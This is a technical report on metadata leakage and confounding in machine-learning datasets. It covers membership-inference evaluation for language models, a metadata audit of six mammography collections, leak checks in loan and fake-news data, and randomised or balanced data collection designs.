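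Researchers still use these sets. *Gap-K%* (2026) tests a new attack on WikiMIA and on a harder set with smaller differences between the groups. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses BookMIA and a newer set that pairs versions of the same Wikipedia article from before and after a cutoff.

### Results from random splits

The best evidence that membership is detectable comes from Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a collection of web texts. To test whether a model had trained on a text, they compared its result on that text with the results of 128 other models, some trained on the text and some not. Because they assigned texts to each model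 at random, a text's date could not predict membership.

For models trained once on the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Repeating the data made membership easier to detect. One model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much. The attack is far too expensive for most outsiders, who would also need similar training data.

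Attacks that need less compute do much worse on random splits. Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on the Pile, a public training collection whose makers had set aside a random part for testing. On six parts of a lightly filtered version, the attacks had AUCs between 0.468 and 0.539.

The filtering was necessary because web text repeats itself. In the Wikipedia part of the Pile, members and non-members shared on average 32.5% of their seven-word sequences, so a "non-member" may be partly in the training data. But deleting the overlapping non-members after the split undoes the randomisation, because ordinary texts disappear from one group and stay in the other. After strict filtering, a blind word classifier reached an AUC of 0.860 on computer code. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that the correct method is to remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting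 it, which nobody can do once a model is trained.

Their solution uses models whose developers published the training data, its shuffled order and copies of the model saved during training. They take a copy saved partway through and treat the texts it had already processed as members and those still to come as non-members. The blind baselines had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on the Pile. Six attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013. These results rule out a strong signal but not a true AUC of 0.52. Few developers release all the material this method needs.

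Weak signs of membership can add up over long texts. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) reports that attacks begin to work at around 10,000 tokens. Dataset inference tests whether a model trained on a whole collection. Small differences in date or style also add up, so these tests need non-members that match the members in both even more than tests on short texts do.

### Matching the two groups

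Where a random split is unavailable, researchers can build a matched test set. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The team matched members and non-members on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. A blind word classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52, partly because the team had chosen the members to match on the same word counts that the classifier uses.

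The best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.68. This attack, one of the simplest, divides a text's score by its compressed size. Much of the success came from three sets of purpose-written mathematics problems, on which the more effective attacks averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else.

The team also repeated the tests without matching, which changed the AUC by up to 0.42. An unmatched set can make an attack look either better or worse. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC rose by 0.29 for the simplest attack and fell by 0.31 for the compression-based one.

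### Evidence for a court

None of this shows how often an attack would wrongly identify a publisher's text as part of a particular commercial model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that publishers cannot estimate this rate from later texts, because those differ from the disputed text. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they still differ. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely to mention it as papers from February. The developer may also have collected texts from a source months before the official cutoff, in which case the source's texts from just before the cutoff were not in the training data either.

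Unpublished drafts have another weakness. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model that never trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the rejected names, because the name appears in reviews and fan pages it did train on.

Their main alternative is to hide a random string in a text before publishing it. Suppose the publisher picks one string at random from 1,000 and later ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model did not train on the chosen string, every rank is equally likely, so the string has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This gives a sound false-positive rate, but only for texts in which the publisher hid a string before release.

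*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to random strings that already exist, such as the hashes (long codes computed from data) found in software. Anyone can generate more strings by the same rule, so the method works even after a model has been trained. It is of little use for novels, which rarely contain such strings, and a hash quoted on other pages could have entered the training data from those pages instead.

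### A model that saw none of the data

Another control is to run the same test on a model that trained on none of the tested data. If the test still separates "members" from "non-members", the two groups must differ in some other way. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, did this for models that make predictions from tables. They recorded how a model responded to altered versions of each table and trained a classifier to predict from these responses whether the table was in the training data. They then kept the tables and labels but replaced the model with TabPFN-2.5, which had trained only on artificial tables.

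| Model tested | AUC | AUC with the blind model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.994 | 0.689 | 0.306 ± 0.005 |
| TabDPT | 0.695 | 0.611 | 0.084 ± 0.034 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.539 | 0.497 | 0.042 ± 0.006 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.542 | 0.560 | −0.018 ± 0.043 |

The first model clearly reveals which tables it trained on, although the blind score of 0.689 shows that the two groups of tables also differ in other ways. For TabDPT, most of the apparent success does not depend on membership, and the difference vanished when the team used logistic regression as the classifier. The last result could mean that the model retains little about its training tables or that the test is too weak to detect what it retains. Wahdany and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely.

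The difference between the two scores is only a rough measure of membership. A model trained on artificial tables may respond less to the differences between the groups than one trained on real tables, which would make the blind score too low. A better control would be a second copy of the tested model, trained on similar real tables but not the disputed ones. Similarly, a control for WikiMIA would need training data from the same years as the tested model's, without the Wikipedia pages in the test, because a model trained only on much older text would not respond to the dates in the same way.

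## How to audit metadata against labels: six mammography datasets and the general method

Researchers found most of the faults described so far only after others had trained models on the data. Yet many of the checks that would have exposed them take minutes and need only a table of metadata and labels. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, ran several such checks on six public collections of mammograms (breast X-rays). In three collections, simple information such as image width and height predicted the diagnosis well enough to exceed the limit they had set.

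They had been preparing to compare quantum and classical models on one of these collections. They expect that, without the checks, every model would have had an AUC close to 1.0, and that this result would have been reproducible but unrelated to cancer. All three work for Qanary, which develops mammography software, and two of them are named on a pending patent for checking input data. They have published their code and derived tables.

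A full audit has six steps:

1. List the recorded metadata, along with anything the files reveal indirectly.
2. Tabulate each field against the label.
3. Measure the strength of each association and compare it with the result for shuffled labels.
4. Train a classifier on the metadata alone, keeping each patient or batch on one side of the split.
5. Test whether a model can recover the metadata from the input.
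6. Test the finished model on data in which the metadata no longer predict the label.

### Listing the metadata

Dates, sites, operators and instruments often have their own columns or header fields. Other metadata are implicit, such as file size, image dimensions, format, folder, file name, the order of the records and the pattern of missing values. *Metadata*, from the documentation of DataEval, a software package for checking image datasets, also recommends properties computed from the images, such as brightness and contrast. These properties are traces rather than metadata, but they can go in the same table.

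Missing values are easy to overlook because software often replaces them with a number. Drenkow and colleagues audited the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, in which a negative number stood for a missing temperature. Many of the attributes that a model could most easily recover from these records indicated whether a value was missing.

Patient numbers also belong on the list. They predicted the disease in the KDD Cup 2008, a breast-cancer competition. *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008) reports that all the training patients numbered above 4,870,000, more than 1,000 people, were healthy. One task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single patient with cancer would disqualify the entry. Perlich's team relied largely on the numbers to submit 1,020 patients, and won by a wide margin. The organisers later explained that they had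 combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

### Tabulating each field against the label

The first dataset in the mammography audit, KAU-BCMD, comes from King Abdulaziz University. Its labels are BI-RADS categories, which radiologists use to rate their suspicion of cancer. Toufah and colleagues compared category 1 (negative) with categories 4 and 5 (suspicious). They first examined a copy they already had, whose origin they could not fully trace.

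| Category | Images | Sizes in pixels (number of images) |
|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS 1 | 1,865 | 2816 × 3584 (1,552), 1284 × 577 (237), 824 × 578 (76) |
| BI-RADS 4 | 102 | 467 × 578 (98), 482 × 578 (4) |
| BI-RADS 5 | 24 | 24 different sizes |

No image size occurs in both the negative and the suspicious class, so anyone can infer the label from the dimensions in the file header. Images in both classes show whole breasts, so close-ups of tumours don't explain the difference. The team suspects that the two classes were exported or cropped separately, but does not know how the files were made.

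The second collection, the Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD), has two parts, with patient identifiers that begin with D1 in one and D2 in the other. Its makers documented this division, but users can easily merge the parts.

| Part | Benign breasts | Malignant breasts | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 544 | 563 | 50.9% |
| D2 | 12 | 753 | 98.4% |

The AUC of the prefix follows from this table. About 57.2% of the malignant breasts are in D2, but only 2.2% of the benign ones are. For a field with two values, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, which gives 0.775 here.

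### Comparing the association with chance

Cramér's V for the CMMD table is 0.51. DataEval's *Parity* function classes values above 0.5 as strong and those between 0.3 and 0.5 as moderate. By default, it flags a field if V exceeds 0.3 and the p-value is below 0.05, though the function is still labelled experimental.

A fixed limit on V can mislead when a field has many values. Suppose 1,000 samples come from 100 operators who have nothing to do with the label. By chance, some operators will handle more of one class, and the ordinary V will be about 0.31. If every sample has a unique value, as with a serial number, V is always 1. DataEval uses a version of V that corrects for this bias, and warns when any combination of field value and class has fewer than five samples. Numeric fields such as dates and serial numbers need grouping into ranges before V is calculated.

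Shuffling the labels gives a similar safeguard for any measure, including AUC. Researchers reassign the labels at random, say 1,000 times, and recalculate the measure each time. If only five shuffled datasets reach the real value, the association is unlikely to be chance. When a patient has several images, researchers should shuffle labels between patients rather than between images, because images of the same patient are not independent. Checking 40 unrelated fields will still produce about two p-values below 0.05, so researchers should correct for the number of tests or treat the results as leads to follow up.

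In a large dataset, even a trivial association can be statistically significant, so researchers also need to judge whether it is strong enough to matter. Drenkow and colleagues warn that their measures are not comparable across datasets, so no single threshold works for all of them.

### Training a metadata-only baseline

Some fields predict the label only in combination, so the next step is to train a classifier on the metadata. Toufah and colleagues used a set of decision trees with default settings, so that nobody could object that they had tuned the test to make datasets fail. For image dimensions, they gave the classifier only width, height, number of pixels and aspect ratio.

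On their first copy of KAU-BCMD, the classifier had an AUC of 1.0000. On a public archive hosted by the dataset-sharing website Kaggle, the mean AUC was 0.979 over 20 repeated splits. The leak is just as complete in the archive, where a lookup of exact image sizes separates the classes perfectly. The AUC is lower because the splits keep each patient's images together. Most BI-RADS 4 images in the archive are 1,267 pixels wide, and the narrower of the two main groups of negatives is 1,284 pixels wide. The only four images that are 1,282 pixels wide are also BI-RADS 4, and all come from one patient. When that patient is in the test data, no training image has that width, and the classifier ranks the four images with the negatives.

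The team then tried three common remedies. After resizing, all images had the same dimensions, so the team gave the classifier four texture statistics instead, which measure sharpness, contrast and the spread of brightness.

| Treatment and information used | First copy | Kaggle archive |
|---|---|---|
| None: dimensions | 1.0000 | 0.979 |
| Resized to 224 × 224: texture | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Shorter side equalised, then resized: texture | 0.930 | 0.853 |
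| Only images below 0.5 megapixels: dimensions and texture | 1.0000 | 0.980 |

Toufah and colleagues suggest that resizing cannot remove the differences between the two classes' images, because they began with different amounts of detail and compression. That is plausible, but texture is a less clean test than dimensions because suspicious breasts may have a different texture. Part of the 0.85 could therefore reflect medical information.

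The table below gives the main results for all six collections. The team's rule was to investigate the data before training any model if the AUC exceeded 0.60.

| Collection | Information used | AUC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, Kaggle archive | dimensions | 0.979 | fail |
| CMMD, both parts | dimensions | 0.500 | pass |
| | texture | 0.628 | fail |
| | D1 or D2 prefix | 0.775 | fail |
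| CMMD, D1 only | dimensions | 0.500 | pass |
| | texture | 0.581 | pass |
| | serial number | 0.993 | fail |
| CBIS-DDSM (scanned film) | dimensions | 0.654 | fail |
| | serial number | 0.540 | pass |
| VinDr-Mammo (60% of the images) | dimensions | 0.573 | pass |
| INbreast | dimensions | 0.486 | pass |
| M-SYNTH (simulated) | whole-image features | 0.507 | pass |
| | breast density and radiation dose | 0.500 | pass |

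Three collections passed every check the team ran, but the team ran only one check each on INbreast and VinDr-Mammo and two on M-SYNTH. All CMMD images have the same dimensions, so checking dimensions could not have revealed a correlation with the labels. The VinDr-Mammo result is below the limit but probably not due to chance, since all 20 splits gave an AUC between 0.565 and 0.580.

Age alone predicted malignancy in CMMD with an AUC of 0.683, which is above the limit, but Toufah and colleagues report this only as context. Older patients in a diagnostic clinic are more likely to have cancer, so the association reflects the disease and is not a reason to stop a study. The figure is still a useful comparison, because an image model that scores 0.68 may have learned little more than to estimate age. Age would be a more serious problem if a dataset's creators had recruited young volunteers as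 the healthy group, so researchers need to know where the association comes from.

### A serial number that predicts the diagnosis

The team found the problem with the two parts of CMMD only because texture failed on the merged data. They then restricted the dataset to D1, where about half the breasts are malignant, and D1 passed both planned checks. Later they gave the classifier only the serial number in the patient identifier, and to their surprise it reached an AUC of 0.9926 on the D1 test data.

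The file lists patients in long runs with the same diagnosis. In ten equal groups by serial number, the malignant shares are 54%, 36%, 89%, 43%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 88%, 100% and 98%. How strong the association appears depends on the measure. The linear correlation between serial number and diagnosis is only about 0.25, and ranking patients by number would give an AUC of about 0.64, but Cramér's V for the ten groups is about 0.79. Decision trees detect the pattern even better because they can find the boundaries of each run.

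An image model cannot read the serial number from the pixels, so this leak is harmless unless something in the images follows the same order. That could happen if the numbers follow the examination dates and the clinic changed its equipment or settings over that time. Toufah and colleagues did not test this, but they had withdrawn D1 from another benchmark because of the leak, which is cautious but reasonable when nobody knows how the order arose. The number can also enter a model by accident, for example if someone leaves the identifier among the input columns.

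The example also shows that passing a check is weak evidence that a dataset has no leaks. A check detects only the kind of leak it tests for, and a single untuned classifier may miss a more complicated pattern.

### The 0.60 limit and choices made after seeing results

Toufah and colleagues set the 0.60 limit in writing before they ran any check on CMMD. They chose it partly because it corresponds to a small difference between the classes, about 0.36 standard deviations if the scores follow normal distributions. They also note that results near chance varied little between splits, with a standard deviation of at most 0.022. But repeated splits reuse the same patients, so this figure understates how much the AUC would vary in a new sample. They calculated no p-values and describe the limit as a screening rule.

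The verdicts on KAU-BCMD and the merged CMMD would not change at any limit between 0.55 and 0.75. VinDr-Mammo and the texture check on D1 would fail at 0.55, and CBIS-DDSM would pass at 0.70.

The team made several choices after seeing results. They examined the first copy of KAU-BCMD before writing a protocol, and added the checks on the CMMD prefix and serial number during the investigation. The protocol is an internal document and was not publicly registered. They ran each classifier only once for the first CMMD checks, so the texture results of 0.628 and 0.581 could fall on the other side of the limit with a different split.

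These choices matter most for CBIS-DDSM, which the team decided afterwards to judge by the mean over 20 splits. On the official split, image dimensions gave an AUC of 0.588 for masses and 0.563 for calcifications (calcium deposits), both below the limit. The calcification figure is weak evidence either way, because the team's copy contained only 37 test images and the standard error is roughly 0.1. The two sets combined gave 0.618. The images are scans of film cropped to the breast, so their dimensions may also reflect breast size. CBIS-DDSM therefore deserves a closer look, but the evidence for a defect is much weaker than for KAU-BCMD.

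The team had also promised that if five further datasets all passed, it would withdraw its claim that the problem is general. It tested three of the five, and only CBIS-DDSM exceeded the limit. The team now claims only that some configurations of a third dataset exceeded the limit.

### Testing whether the input reveals the metadata

Researchers test whether the input contains information about a metadata field by training a model to predict the field from the input. They should do this separately within each class, because otherwise the model could recognise the class and use it to guess the field.

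Perlich and colleagues did this for the KDD Cup data. Using only image regions without cancer, each described by 117 measurements, they trained a logistic regression to predict which range a patient's number fell in. It identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75. They concluded that every competitor had probably benefited from the leak, including those who never looked at the patient numbers, though the test shows only that the measurements contained traces of the number range, not that competitors' models used them.

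Drenkow and colleagues follow the same principle, training one model per class and combining their predictions on held-out data. When the inputs help to cause the label, they instead train a single model on all the data, because separating the data by label can then create false associations. For example, suppose a patient can die from either a wound or an infection, and the two are unrelated. Among patients who died, those without a wound are more likely to have had an infection, so the two appear related.

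The same method would show whether the serial numbers in D1 matter. An auditor would train a model to predict the number from mammograms of benign breasts only, then from those of malignant breasts only. The two-stage proxy test used for molecules also predicts the label from the recovered metadata.

### Testing the trained model

Even a perfect association with a visible condition may have little effect on a model. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish breast MRI slices with a tumour from slices without one.

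The researchers built training sets in which one recorded property completely determined the label. In one set, all the slices with tumours came from Caucasian patients and all those without came from Asian patients. They then tested the networks on randomly chosen patients, for whom the property did not predict the label. The table gives the accuracy of two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B.

| Property tied to the label | Validation data, tie intact | Test data, no tie |
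|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75%, 76% | 77%, 81% |
| Type of surgery | 70%, 75% | 74%, 77% |
| Menopause | 85%, 71% | 71%, 69% |
| Ethnicity | 85%, 81% | 72%, 71% |
| Scanner's magnetic field strength | 99%, 99% | 52%, 55% |
| Image upright or flipped | 100%, 100% | 52%, 52% |

Cramér's V between property and label was 1 in every training set except the first, but only field strength and orientation reduced the networks' performance to chance, even though people cannot see the difference in field strength. The smaller drops in performance for ethnicity and menopause may partly reflect smaller training sets. No one could have predicted from an audit of the table alone which properties the networks would exploit.

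Toufah and colleagues trained no diagnostic model, so they could not measure how much one would rely on these shortcuts. The most direct way to measure this is with a matched test set, like the one that revealed the hip-fracture model's reliance on shortcuts.

A correlation between a model's predictions and the metadata doesn't show that the model uses the metadata. In the example with 90 As and 10 Bs on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday, a perfect model that doesn't use the day will still output "A" mostly on Monday. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposes a partial confounder test that accounts for this. The test shuffles the metadata many times while preserving their relation to the label. With two days and two classes, this is much like swapping days only between samples of the same class. If the model's output is more strongly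 related to the real days than to nearly all the shuffled ones, the class alone cannot explain the relation.

The test needs only the labels, predictions and metadata, and does not require retraining the model. It detected confounding in several cases in models trained on brain scans of 1,865 people, even after standard corrections. A positive result does not always mean that the model uses a shortcut. A noisier scanner could lower a model's confidence on every image, which would also make its output depend on the scanner.

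*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* describes another approach, which is to shuffle the labels only within each site and retrain the model. In the example, Monday would still have 90 As and 10 Bs, so a model that had learned only the day would still be 90% accurate. The accuracy of the model trained on the original labels must exceed 90% to be evidence that it has learned something else. Ordinary shuffling would give a baseline of 50%, which is far too low.

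All these tests need some images that break the association between metadata and label. In KAU-BCMD, no image size occurs in both classes, so a test set balanced by size is impossible, and swapping sizes within a class would prove nothing. The D2 part of CMMD has only 12 benign breasts. In such cases, the audit can show that the data are unsuitable, but testing the model requires data from elsewhere.

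### Automated checks in other fields

Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, assembled 19 public datasets for predicting whether borrowers will default. They mainly target columns that lenders fill in after the outcome, such as the amount recovered from a bad loan, but some of their eight automated checks also apply to data collection conditions. These checks flag identifiers, missing values that predict the label, and a correlation above 0.1 between row order and label.

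The row-order check would probably have caught the problem in D1, where the correlation is about 0.25. It would miss a file with benign cases in the middle and equal numbers of malignant ones at each end, because the linear correlation would be zero. A tree-based classifier would find that pattern easily.

An earlier rule in the same project removed any column that alone had an AUC above 0.95. In records from the lender Bondora, that rule would remove only one of the 31 columns filled in after the outcome. Together, the other 30 predicted default perfectly, while the 46 legitimate columns gave an AUC of 0.768. Testing metadata fields only one at a time could likewise miss fields that together predict the label. The project's test for each column is now whether the lender could have known its value when the customer applied.

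Another leak, in a set of small-business loans, depended on whether the recorded term was a multiple of 12 months. When it was, 3.6% of borrowers defaulted, compared with 87.7% for other terms, because loans that ran their full course lasted a whole number of years. A divisibility check now looks for such patterns. Liashkov and colleagues also test every check on a reconstruction of the leak it should find and on a harmless case it should ignore. Other audits could easily do something similar by adding an artificial column that predicts the label and confirming that the software flags it.

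For text, Verma recommends training a metadata-only baseline, counting duplicates and testing on different topics or sources. In the fake-news audit, running the whole analysis with shuffled labels gave an AUC of 0.497. As in the cancer microbiome study, this control can detect some programming errors but not a shortcut.

The usual validation score did not show the problem either. A neural network trained on some topics had an F1 score of 0.9995 on held-out articles from the same topics and 0.26 on articles from other topics. The score dropped partly because fake articles were much rarer in the new topics, but it was still only 0.69 on a sample with the original share of fakes. Splitting the articles by date instead of topic barely lowered the F1 score, since the publishers' styles had hardly changed. On short political statements from another dataset, three models had AUCs between 0.54 and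 0.57.

General-purpose packages can save time on the early steps of an audit, but someone still has to decide which fields to include. DataEval's *Identifying Bias and Correlations Guide* describes a function that measures the mutual information between metadata and labels, and Cleanlab's *Datalab guides* list checks for identifier columns and for image properties that correlate with the label.

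### When nobody recorded the metadata

Several tools look for shortcuts inside a trained model, but many still need the suspected attribute to be recorded for every sample. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 methods, most of which examine a network's representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each input. On artificial data without any shortcut, three of the methods raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms. On real chest X-rays, the package detected traces of sex, age and race, but only because the researchers had recorded all three.

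*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution maps from the model under test, a model trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute. These maps estimate how much each part of an image influenced a prediction. If the model under test ranks the regions of an image more like the attribute model does, it may be using the attribute. Nobody has to mark the suspicious region in advance, but training the other two models requires a record of the attribute.

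Other methods can work without any such record. Achara and colleagues cite an earlier study that grouped attribution maps to find strategies a model used repeatedly. If the maps in one group all highlight the same corner of the image, for example, that group would be worth checking. Attribution maps help little with a condition that affects the whole image, such as a scanner's field strength. Cajas and colleagues describe methods that group similar representations to find types of input on which a model often fails. These methods will miss a shortcut that works for every image in the dataset, because it causes no errors there.

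Reconstructing the missing metadata is often easier. File headers, compression settings, image sizes and record order may identify the source even when the dataset has no column for it. If they do not, researchers can remove the relevant content and test whether a classifier still predicts the label. Dennler and colleagues did this by using only the signal recorded before the gas arrived. For an X-ray, researchers could use only the background outside the body. A score well above chance would show that something other than the relevant content predicts the label, even if researchers cannot identify it.

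## Removing the correlation: changing the collection and correcting the data

When researchers find in an audit that metadata predict the label, they can change how they collect data or correct the data they already have. Changing the collection is better when possible, because it can also protect against conditions that nobody recorded. Correction works only for known conditions, usually discards much of the information in the dataset, and is sometimes impossible.

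### What each change to collection achieves

In the example from the start of this report, a laboratory measured 90 As and 10 Bs on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday. If it had chosen Monday's 100 samples at random from all 200, they would have included 50 of each class on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A split of 60 to 40 or more uneven would have had a probability of less than 1%.

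The same draw protects against conditions that nobody wrote down. If the room was warmer on Tuesday, about as many As as Bs were affected, because the draw ignores class. The same is true of a new bottle of reagent or a tired operator. This balance holds on average, but any single draw can still be uneven.

The laboratory has to randomize individual samples rather than whole classes. If it flips a coin to decide whether all the As go on Monday or on Tuesday, day and class remain completely confounded. It should also randomize the order within each day, or the hour can predict the class.

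Randomising takes time, and an operator who keeps switching between classes can mix up samples. It may also change what an experiment measures, as the original team argued about showing pictures in random order during brain recordings. Many short blocks in random order are a reasonable compromise.

Balancing the classes within each day, machine and operator prevents chance correlations between class and those conditions. It requires having the samples, or at least knowing their classes, before measurement starts, which is easy with stored blood samples but hard with patients who arrive when they are ill. It also covers only the conditions chosen for balancing. The usual advice is therefore to balance the few conditions likely to matter most and randomise everything else.

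A single processing route sends all classes through the same export software, file format, compression and laboratory. This prevents the differences in image size and format that revealed the labels in the mammography and image-detection datasets. It may require returning to the original files or processing old samples again, and it can't undo earlier differences, such as JPEG compression in photographs from the web.

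Researchers can find a correlation that remains in the data only if they recorded the collection conditions, although recording them does not remove the correlation. Keeping these records takes little effort in a laboratory. When the data come from people, privacy law limits what researchers may collect, so they have to decide in advance which facts they will need.

### Why small samples need a plan

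Randomisation is less reliable in small experiments. If a laboratory randomly splits ten samples of class A and ten of class B evenly between two days, there is an 18% chance that one day will get at least seven of the A samples. Stratified randomisation prevents this by drawing lots separately within each class, so that each day gets five samples of each. Older patients could still end up mostly on one day, because the draw balances only class and not age.

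In *Propensity scores as a novel method to guide sample allocation*, Carry, Vigers and colleagues (2023) tested a way to balance several characteristics at once. They used real gene-expression data from 60 people, split into 30 "cases" and 30 "controls" who differed in age and long-term blood sugar. They then had to divide the 60 people among three batches of 20.

Their algorithm checks all of the roughly 30 million ways to choose ten of the 30 cases. For each choice, a logistic regression estimates every case's propensity score, which is its probability of being in the chosen ten given its age and blood sugar. If the average score is about the same inside and outside the group, the group is balanced. The algorithm picks three balanced groups of cases and three of controls, then looks for the best way to pair each case group with a control group to form a batch.

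The team added artificial batch effects to the 10,000 most variable genes and estimated the difference between cases and controls for each gene. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over 1,000 simulations, of the largest error in any gene.

| Allocation to batches | Before correction | After ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple randomisation | 0.306 ± 0.145 | 0.316 ± 0.164 |
| Stratified by case and control | 0.281 ± 0.118 | 0.274 ± 0.118 |
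| Planned with propensity scores | 0.172 ± 0.013 | 0.176 ± 0.013 |

Planning reduced the largest error by about 40% and made it far more predictable. Part of that predictability is presumably automatic, because the algorithm should pick the same allocation every time, while randomisation picks a new one. It still matters to someone who can run only one experiment. Carry and colleagues note that randomisation gives unbiased estimates on average, but that repeating an experiment to obtain the average is very costly.

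Stratifying by class did not reduce the error in the estimated effect of age. The largest error averaged 0.0112 with both simple and stratified randomisation, and 0.0062 with planned allocation. ComBat, the correction program used in genomics, helped more for a single gene linked to age, where it cut the average error under simple randomisation by about 70%. Planned allocation gave an even lower error without any correction.

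The batch effects were simulated, the data came from one experiment, and the algorithm was given every characteristic that mattered, which a real laboratory won't know. A fully planned allocation also loses some of the protection that chance provides against unrecorded conditions. For larger experiments, where checking every allocation would take too long, the team suggests drawing a manageable number of random allocations and keeping the most balanced one. This seems preferable even for small experiments, because it keeps an element of chance.

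### When nobody can assign the condition

Researchers cannot decide who catches an infection or who volunteers for a study. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported that software could detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing or speech, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, checked this claim for the British government using recordings from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive.

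The volunteers came through two channels. Test and Trace was the national testing service, which people mostly used because they had symptoms or had met someone infected. REACT-1 was a survey that tested a random sample of the population. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (Pigoli, Baker and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts for the first 37,018 usable submissions.

| | Infected | Not infected |
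|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |
| With symptoms | 12,753 | 5,548 |
| Without symptoms | 446 | 18,271 |

The recruitment channel alone identifies the label for 97% of these people. One reason is that the study at first contacted Test and Trace users only after a positive result. Test and Trace users who had symptoms but tested negative were also much less likely to take part.

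Recruitment also exaggerated the link between symptoms and infection. Coppock and colleagues compare their volunteers with an illustrative population in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms. Among the volunteers, the figures were 96% and 27%. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the volunteers and 0.15 in the illustrative population. Much of that gap arises because a third of the volunteers were infected, compared with only 2% of the illustrative population. If a third of the illustrative population were infected, its correlation would be about 0.45. The AUC does not depend on the share of people infected. Predicting infection from whether a person has symptoms gives an AUC of 0.85 among the volunteers and 0.73 in the illustrative population.

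The best audio model, a neural network that classified recordings of people reading one sentence aloud, had an AUC of 0.846 on a random split, about the same as the yes-or-no question.

The researchers then built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. According to a preprint with the same title (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023), they matched the two groups on recruitment channel, ten-year age band, gender, cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom. In the table, the first two columns of results come from Pigoli and colleagues, who used a slightly larger matched set, and the last comes from Coppock and colleagues.

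| Test set | Metadata and symptoms only | Simple audio classifier | Best audio network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Designed to be difficult | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Matched | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The difficult test set contained languages, ethnic groups and places that were missing from the training data, and extra people from rare groups, such as those infected without symptoms. The network still had an AUC of 0.80 on this set, which many researchers would consider a strict test. Its AUC was 0.82 on people who joined after November 2021, because they had joined through the same two channels. Matching these later volunteers as well lowered the AUC to 0.62.

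The remaining 0.62 is above chance, but it may not come from the infection. The classifier that used no audio also reached 0.59 on matched people, probably because the matching left out some details, such as fever and loss of taste. The team also replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. The simple audio classifier still had an AUC of 0.55, which suggests some difference other than infection. The team calls these checks inconclusive.

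Matching on symptoms is also a severe test, because COVID-19 causes coughs, and a model that detects them is using relevant information. To find out whether recordings add anything to a questionnaire, which is what matters in practice, the team built a test set that resembled the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people. A classifier given symptoms and personal details had an AUC of 0.757, the audio network 0.733, and a combination of the two 0.787. On another group's dataset, the symptom classifier scored 0.81 and the audio network 0.68.

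The combination's gain of 0.03 is statistically significant, so the recordings may add a little. But the people in the test set came from the same study, and unrecorded differences between the channels could explain some of the gain. When the team estimated how many infections each method would prevent, neither the questionnaire nor the combination was better in every scenario.

Matching after collection discarded most of the data. It kept 1,814 of the 11,121 people in the difficult test set and 5,198 of the 25,897 in the training set. Pigoli and colleagues recommend watching for such imbalances during recruitment and trying harder to enrol the missing groups, which here would have been people with symptoms who tested negative.

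### Subsampling and reweighting

The simplest correction is to delete the metadata fields, which is enough if they leave no trace in the rest of the data, as may be true of a serial number. Otherwise, deleting the fields leaves the traces in place. Resizing did not remove them from the mammograms, and augmentation and adversarial removal only weakened them in photographs.

Subsampling breaks the correlation by discarding data. In the 90/10 example, the rarest combinations are B on Monday and A on Tuesday, with ten samples each. To balance the table, the laboratory has to cut the other two groups to ten samples each, which leaves 40 of the original 200.

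Reweighting keeps every sample but makes the rare ones count for more. If each of the four groups is to count as 50 samples, those in the large groups get a weight of 50/90, or 0.556, and those in the small groups a weight of 5. The day then no longer predicts the class. But half of the total weight now rests on 20 samples, so their peculiarities have a large influence. The effective sample size expresses this loss:

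n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 200² / (180 × 0.556² + 20 × 5²) = 40,000 / 556 ≈ 72

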